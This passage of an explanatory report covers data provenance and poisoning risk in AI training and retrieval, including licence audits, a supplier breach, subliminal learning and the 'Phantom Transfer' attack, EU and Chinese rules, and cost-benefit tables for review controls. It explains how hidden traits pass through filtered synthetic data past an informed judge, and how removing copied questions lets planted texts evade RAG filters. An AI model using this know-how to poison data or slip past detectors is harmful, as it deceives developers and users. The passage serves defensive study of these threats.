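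Records also get lost between dataset and model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked at 152,246 models on Hugging Face, nearly all of which had at least one "like". They could link only 26% to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets named by the models these were derived from. Among datasets labelled with a common permissive licence, 96.5% lacked the licence text. When a dataset did have complete paperwork, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice.

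These audits checked licences, which are among the easiest facts about a dataset to record. If licences are missing or wrong this often, records of who edited the examples are unlikely to be better. A wrong licence is not itself evidence that a dataset was poisoned.

### Purchased and human-labelled data

Other fine-tuning data comes from firms that hire contractors to write and rate answers. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that one of these firms, Scale AI, kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. An outsider who rewrote the instructions for raters could have changed many examples without touching the dataset, though nobody is known to have done so.

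Mercor, which supplies training data to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that attackers reached it through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to language models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and one lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web (2026). Within weeks, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. The exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, according to Bindley (2026) in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*.

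The case shows that a buyer can be exposed through software its supplier depends on, which the buyer may never have heard of. The lawsuits concern leaked data, so the case is not evidence of poisoning, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to change them.

A buyer can limit the damage in several ways:

- It can ask the supplier to sign each batch, keep a fingerprint of what arrived, and record which contractor wrote each example.
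- It can slip in questions with known answers, and have a second contractor redo a sample.
- It can cap the number of examples per contractor. Percentage caps allow too much, as the backdoor experiments showed, but a cap of 200 examples means spreading 100,000 examples over at least 500 people. Somebody with several accounts could still get around it.
- It can store bought data in a separate area and copy it to the training environment only after these checks. OWASP recommends this separation, and also alerts for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours.

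### Traits that pass through synthetic data

More and more training examples come from other models. Longpre and colleagues found that the amount of synthetic text in public fine-tuning datasets, relative to encyclopedia text, grew from less than 0.1% in 2020 to 10% in 2024. Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is a form of distillation.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from text with no visible connection to them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out replies that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked about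 its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

Checking the content of such data does not help, because none of the lists mentions a wolf. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that partly explains the effect. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

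Nief and colleagues think the danger is smaller than it looks. They trained their student models with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the rest unchanged. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. When they removed the model's standing instructions before asking the question, the figure fell from 50% to 13%. But many companies fine-tune with LoRA and use the same standing instructions throughout, so these conditions are not unusual. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

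A stronger attack works between unrelated models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told a Google model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the remainder. They then applied further defences, including a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, it named the target as its favourite at these rates:

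| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Students trained on clean data scored near zero. Filtering failed because the informed judge flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues also call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, which seems too harsh, since it cut the rate from 60% to 33% on average, though it apparently did nothing for the United Kingdom. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance.

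Unlike the 250-document backdoor, this attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. In most of the tests, every example was poisoned. Mixing data from several independent teachers should weaken the attack by lowering the poisoned share.

Other defences change the training instead of the data. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalize the student for drifting away from the original model early on:

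loss = error on the training text + *λ* · KL(original model ‖ student)

The KL term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight *λ* stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. When students learned from a biased teacher's solutions to maths problems with this method, the chance of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 under ordinary training. Maths accuracy rose by 22 points instead of 23, though one of the five models gained 7 points less than it did under ordinary training. Rewording the prompts in the data often failed to stop the transfer.

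*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) describes a more targeted method, which limits movement along the one direction associated with a trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

Egan and colleagues try to find a trait that nobody has named. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. Skills should vary with the task, while a hidden trait should appear in every dataset to about the same degree. With Δ̄ as the average change and *S* as a measure of how much the changes differ between datasets, the suspected trait lies in the direction

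*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ Δ̄.

Exaggerating that direction made the model bring up its hidden favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing the direction suppressed the preference while barely affecting performance on the tasks. The penalty that Yanagisawa and colleagues use does not require knowledge of the trait, although Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences do. Egan and colleagues' method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to inspect the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and the published tests cover only animal preferences.

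A company that buys synthetic data can at least require the seller to identify the teacher model. The record for each batch should name the model, its version and its standing instructions, since in these experiments a single added instruction created the trait. The batch should get no higher trust grade than the teacher. Testing the student model after training also helps, within limits. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions flagged all of the plainly biased students but also about 30% of the clean ones, and they worked much less well when the bias needed a trigger.

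### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with training data in three places:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Manage training data properly, including its origin and how the provider collected it (Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into products |
| Take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
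| Publish a summary of the content used for training (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 for new models, August 2, 2027 for older ones |

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the one for products. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

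The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary of training data since August 2026. Its template asks for the main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A poisoned page on a minor website would therefore not show up in the summary, though a buyer can use it to compare developers.

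Most companies that fine-tune a model don't have to publish anything. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk either, so the shop would have none of the three duties.

### Legal duties in China

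Chinese rules are more specific about checking the data. The 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to use data from lawful sources. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, added numbers that companies use in the safety assessment they submit before launch. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company has to:

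- sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful
- keep a licence for open data, a contract for bought data and a collection record for data it gathers itself
- have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass
- check at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifiers, with a pass rate of at least 98%

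The tracing rule would help an investigator after an attack. The sampling rules target prohibited content and set their thresholds as percentages, so they are badly suited to finding a few hundred planted documents. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random check of 4,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. The 10% sample would include about 25, but a classifier trained to find banned political or sexual content would be unlikely to flag them.

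## Weighing the cost and choosing how much to control

Adopting every available control would be expensive and still leave an organization open to some attacks, so the organization has to weigh each control's cost and drawbacks against the losses it might prevent. Provenance and permission checks take milliseconds, and filtering used less than 1% of the computation in the best-documented training run, so computing power is rarely the obstacle. Staff time costs far more, and strict controls also delay documents, worsen search results and shut out useful sources.

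### Staff time and delay

In June 2026, full-time staff cost private US employers an average of $54.00 per hour worked, including benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At that rate, spending two minutes on a document would cost $1.80. Two minutes is a guess, but the costs of similar work fall on both sides of $1.80. *Learning from Litigation* (2024) puts legal document review at $0.50 to $1.00 per document, and *Better Bill GPT* (2025) puts the cost of checking a legal invoice at $4.27. *The emergence of Large Language Models as a tool in literature reviews* (2024) assumes that a researcher screens 40 abstracts or 10 full papers an hour, which at $54.00 an hour would cost $1.35 per abstract or $5.40 per paper. None of these readers was looking for forgeries, which may take longer because the reader has to check the facts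 against other sources.

Models are much cheaper. *Learning from Litigation* reports a cost of about 0.2 cents per document, though prices may have changed since 2024. In *Better Bill GPT*, models made the right approval decision on up to 92% of invoices, compared with at most 72% for experienced lawyers. That accuracy may not carry over to forged documents, because an invoice can be checked against the client's billing rules, while a forged returns policy may break no rule that a model can look up.

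The US State Department has used machine screening on a large scale for a different purpose. It trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about which diplomatic cables must stay secret after 25 years. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership Program Inspires an AI Revolution at the State Department* puts the development cost at $400,000.

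People still did a fair amount of the work. According to figures published by the National Academies, the model at first made confident predictions for only 61% of cables. After staff checked a random 2.5% of its predictions and retrained it, they accepted its decision on 80% of cables and decided another 18% themselves. A company screening for poisoned data has no comparable archive of past decisions to train a model on.

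Review also delays new documents. Suppose staff add or change 400 documents each working day, which take about 13 hours to read. Two reviewers can keep up. One reviewer working seven hours clears 210, so the queue grows by 190 a day. After a year it holds 47,500 documents, which would take that reviewer more than ten months to clear. The State Department's public records office had more than 20,000 cases pending, and its average request took 190 days, even with 267 full-time staff and spending of $65 million a year. A records request takes far more work than a wiki edit, but either queue grows whenever reviewers fall even slightly behind.

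### Search quality and lost sources

A filter that removes suspicious documents also removes some good ones. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran several published filters on the same four document collections:

| Filter | Good documents rejected | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
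| TrustRAG, clustering only | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

The delays come from a desktop computer without a graphics processor, so a company's servers would probably be faster. The rejections are harder to fix. If the shop keeps only one copy of its returns policy, a filter that rejects 24% of good documents could remove the only correct answer about a quarter of the time. Buyers often cannot look up a filter's false alarm rate, since 12 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed did not report it for the setting they used.

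Published detection rates may also be too high. The PoisonedRAG software puts the target question at the front of each planted text, and at least 8 of the 21 evaluations used such texts. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the system still retrieved 93% of the planted texts, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

Some defences also disturb answers when nobody is attacking, as Dahal and Xiong found with TrustRAG.

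Nobody seems to have measured how much is lost when strict rules exclude useful sources. The closest public measure is probably the share of tasks an agent can still finish, which fell from 84% to 50% under the FIDES rules. An organization can estimate its own loss by asking its system a hundred ordinary questions with and without a source it plans to block, then counting the answers that get worse.

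### What secrecy labels have cost the US government

The US government has graded documents for secrecy since 1940, so its spending gives some idea of what a strict scheme costs over time. The Federation of American Scientists reports that classification cost $9.2 billion in 2005, of which the government paid $7.7 billion. In fiscal year 2017, the estimated cost to the government was over $18.39 billion, according to infoDOCKET (2018).

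Most of this money goes on the duties that follow from a label, such as background checks, secure buildings and secure computers, and little goes on choosing the label. A company would face the same pattern on a smaller scale, because it has to encrypt, restrict and monitor every file it unnecessarily labels "confidential".

The totals are rough, and the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, now says its cost data varies too much from year to year to support reliable conclusions. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists reported spending on clearance investigations as $1.5 billion in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office cannot tell whether spending changed or agencies counted it differently.

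There is better evidence that officials classify too much. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023) lists official studies since 1956 that reached this conclusion. One, in 1970, suggested that classified scientific and technical information could be cut by as much as 90%. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-57* cites expert estimates that 50% to 90% of classified material could safely be public. These figures are opinions, not measurements, and Goitein works for an institute that campaigns against excessive secrecy. However, only 8% of government employees' formal challenges to particular classifications succeeded, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), though that figure is weak evidence about the millions of documents nobody challenged.

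Goitein's explanation is that officials face harsh penalties for releasing something sensitive and none for hiding something harmless. Inheritance then multiplies the mistakes. In 2017 officials made about 50,000 original decisions to classify information and nearly 50 million derivative ones, or about a thousand for every original decision. In a derivative decision, a new document takes its classification from an older source, which is an application of the highest-grade rule for derived data.

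Even trained staff often mislabel documents. In 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34%. The most common error was attributing a document to several sources without listing them, which left its provenance record missing. Eight of the nine classification guides the office examined also had defects, and at one agency none of the employees interviewed used the guide.

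New schemes also spread slowly. A 2010 order created a single set of labels for sensitive but unclassified information, and agencies had until the end of 2020 to adopt a policy. Half of them had done so by the end of fiscal year 2024. The pandemic and the possibility that the scheme would be replaced caused part of the delay.

Removing labels can take even longer than adding them. The American Historical Association reports that State Department reviewers can process at most eight million pages a year, while the Obama Presidential Library holds about 250 terabytes of digital records. That is about 1.6 billion pages at the association's conversion rate, or 200 years of work if the department had to review them all. A department official expects the cable workload alone to grow fivefold, according to a Federal News Network (2026) feature sponsored by a software vendor. The Public Interest Declassification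 Board still treated over-classification as a priority in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), partly because it slows the sharing of intelligence.

A company can delete old files because it doesn't have to keep them for historians, but its staff may face the same incentives when they assign trust grades. A reviewer gets blamed for admitting a forged policy but probably hears nothing after blocking a useful manual. The company can counter these incentives by giving secrecy grades an expiry date, letting staff appeal, and counting wrongly blocked documents as errors.

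### How many organizations have these controls

| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026) | Thales | More than 3,100 people in 20 countries | 34% know where all their data is, and 39% can classify all of it |
| Cloud Security Alliance's *Unstructured Data Surges as Enterprises Struggle to Maintain Visibility and Security* (2026) | Thales | 210 IT and security professionals | 9% can scan documents, emails and similar data in real time, and 23% cannot scan them at all |
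| IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) | IBM | 602 organizations that had a data breach | 40% use access controls on AI models and data |

Thales and IBM both sell data security, so both benefit from finding gaps. Thales also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's questions. None of the published results covers trust grades, which are probably much rarer than secrecy labels.

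The answers may still be too optimistic. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 75% of organizations were confident they could secure their unstructured data, but 68% said that less than 80% of it was protected.

IBM also reports that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 21% of breaches involved AI systems, up from 13% a year earlier. If the 92% and the 40% in the table describe the same controls, AI breaches affected about 32% of organizations without them and 4% of those with them. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because an organization that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper". The survey is therefore weak evidence about how many breaches access controls prevent, though it is decent evidence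 that they are often missing.

The causes of these breaches are some reason to spend money elsewhere. IBM (2026) lists compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%) as the most common causes of breaches targeting AI. In the Thales survey, 7% of respondents whose organizations had suffered a breach blamed poor data classification or handling, and 28% blamed misconfiguration or human error. However, both surveys probably undercount poisoning, because a false answer is harder to notice than a stolen database.

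### The arguments for and against strict control

The best argument for strict control is that a few planted documents are enough for an attack to succeed and a random sample will probably miss them, so checking only some of the documents leaves an attacker plenty of opportunity.

That is true, but reading everything helps only if readers recognize what they find. If they recognize half of planted texts, they will miss at least one of five 97% of the time. To catch all five 95% of the time, they would have to recognize 99% of planted texts. That is hardly possible in two minutes when the forgery is a normal policy with one wrong number. Finding one text may lead an investigator to the others, but only if the company knows who added each document. The argument therefore supports recording the origin of every document, which software can do cheaply, more than reading every document.

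The best argument against strict control is that an attacker who needs only a few documents can plant them in the 1% that a company has not vetted. Limits on agents' actions work however the false text got in. Suppose a shop's agent can refund at most $2,000 a day and an accountant checks the refunds every week. A forged policy, an injected instruction or a backdoor in the model could then cost at most $14,000 in refunds before the accountant's next check.

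This argument is strong for agents that spend money, but a cap does not protect an engineer who reads a false pressure limit and acts on it. Many limits also depend on grading, because software cannot require account numbers to come from a trusted source until someone has decided which sources to trust. And 99% coverage does help against people who are not deliberately looking for the uncovered 1%, such as an employee who saves an outdated price list by mistake. Such mistakes are probably more common than attacks.

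A company gets more from fully controlling the few sources that matter most and limiting what its agents can do than from 99% coverage of the whole corpus, so neither argument justifies spreading effort evenly.

### A decision for a company with a million documents

Suppose a company's assistant can search a million documents over the course of a year. The company is considering four kinds of review, and most of the inputs have to be guesses:

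| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed documents | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Documents that can trigger a payment or safety decision | 5,000 | Assumed |
| Reading time | 2 minutes, or 10 for payment and safety documents | Assumed |
| Planted texts a reader recognizes | 50%, or 90% in 10 minutes with a second source to check | Assumed |
| Share of possible losses that arise from new documents | 80% | Assumed |
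| Share that arises from payment and safety questions | 70% | Assumed |
| Chance of a damaging attack in a year without review | 2% | Assumed |
| Staff cost | $54.00 an hour | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Machine screening | $0.002 per document | *Learning from Litigation* |
| Good documents the machine flags | 10% | Close to RAGuard's rate |
| Planted texts the machine flags | 25% | Close to RAGuard's rate without the copied question |

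With *p* as the yearly chance of an attack, *L* as the loss it would cause, *r* as the share of losses that review prevents and *C* as the cost of review, a control pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*, or *L* > *C* / (*p* × *r*).

Reading everything prevents 50% of losses, because readers recognize half of the planted texts. Reading only new documents prevents 80% × 50%, or 40%. With machine screening, a person reads whatever the machine flags, so *r* is 25% × 50%, or 12.5%. Reviewing the payment and safety sources prevents 70% × 90%, or 63%, but only if the assistant answers payment and safety questions solely from reviewed documents.

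| What people read | Hours | Cost | Loss per attack that would justify it | Yearly chance that would justify it, for a $5.89 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33,333 | $1,800,000 | $180 million | 61% |
| What the machine flags | 3,333 | $182,000 | $73 million | 25% |
| New and changed documents | 3,333 | $180,000 | $22.5 million | 7.6% |
| Payment and safety sources | 833 | $45,000 | $3.6 million | 1.2% |

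The $5.89 million is IBM's average loss from security incidents involving prompt injection. It is a rough stand-in because there is no public average for a poisoned document, and many false answers would cost far less. With that loss and a 2% chance of attack, only the review of payment and safety sources is worth its cost.

Since so many inputs are guesses, it matters whether the ranking survives changes to them. The next table gives the loss per attack that would justify each option, in millions of dollars:

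| Changed assumption | Everything | What the machine flags | New documents | Payment and safety sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 73 | 22.5 | 3.6 |
| The yearly chance of attack is 10% | 36 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| A two-minute reading costs $0.50, the cheapest legal rate | 50 | 21 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Payment and safety questions account for 20% of losses | 180 | 73 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 50,000 documents can trigger payments or safety decisions | 180 | 73 | 22.5 | 36 |
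| The machine flags 1% of good documents and 90% of planted ones | 180 | 2.2 | 22.5 | 3.6 |

Reading everything is always the worst choice or close to it. Reviewing payment and safety sources is better value than reading only new documents as long as those sources contain fewer than about 31,500 documents. A company may therefore save more by cutting the number of sources that can trigger a payment than by hiring reviewers.

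The value of machine screening depends almost entirely on how good the filter is. A much better filter would make it the best of the four options, even if the stronger model cost somewhat more per document. Before paying for a filter, a company should therefore plant a few hundred harmless forgeries in a test copy of its corpus, without copying any questions into them, and measure how many the filter catches. The result would also change if the company had to build its own filter and spend the $400,000 that the State Department spent on development.

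A small business can use the same calculation. If only 50 documents affect the shop's refunds, checking each for ten minutes takes about eight hours and costs $450. At a 2% chance of attack, the review would be worthwhile if a forged policy could cost about $36,000. With refund losses capped at $14,000, the chance of attack would have to be about 5%. The cap already removes much of the risk the review would address, but the review might still pay for itself by finding honest mistakes.

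### Matching controls to the system

Nobody has measured the return on each control, so the choices in the table below are judgements based on these costs. A public chatbot can usually avoid secrecy controls by having nothing secret in its index, but a staff assistant needs them because its value comes from internal files. An agent that spends money can cause a loss before anyone reads its answer, so it justifies the strictest rules for each document. A model trainer has more reason to check data in advance than the operator of a retrieval system, because the effects of poisoned data are hard to remove from a trained model.

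| System | Controls that probably repay their cost | Controls that probably do not |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | An index of published pages with named owners, regular tests of important questions, and links to sources | Permission checks for each user, or signatures on every page |
| Staff assistant | Permission checks on every search, default grades for each source, and review of documents behind safety, pay and legal answers | Reading every wiki edit, or blocking everything without a label |
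| Agent that can spend money | Spending caps, a second person to approve new payees, payment details taken only from reviewed sources, and isolated reading of outside text | Reading documents that cannot affect a payment or another important action |
| Model trainer | Fixed snapshots with fingerprints, automated filters, records of suppliers and teacher models, and human checks of fine-tuning examples | Having people read the pretraining text, or sampling it at random to find poison |
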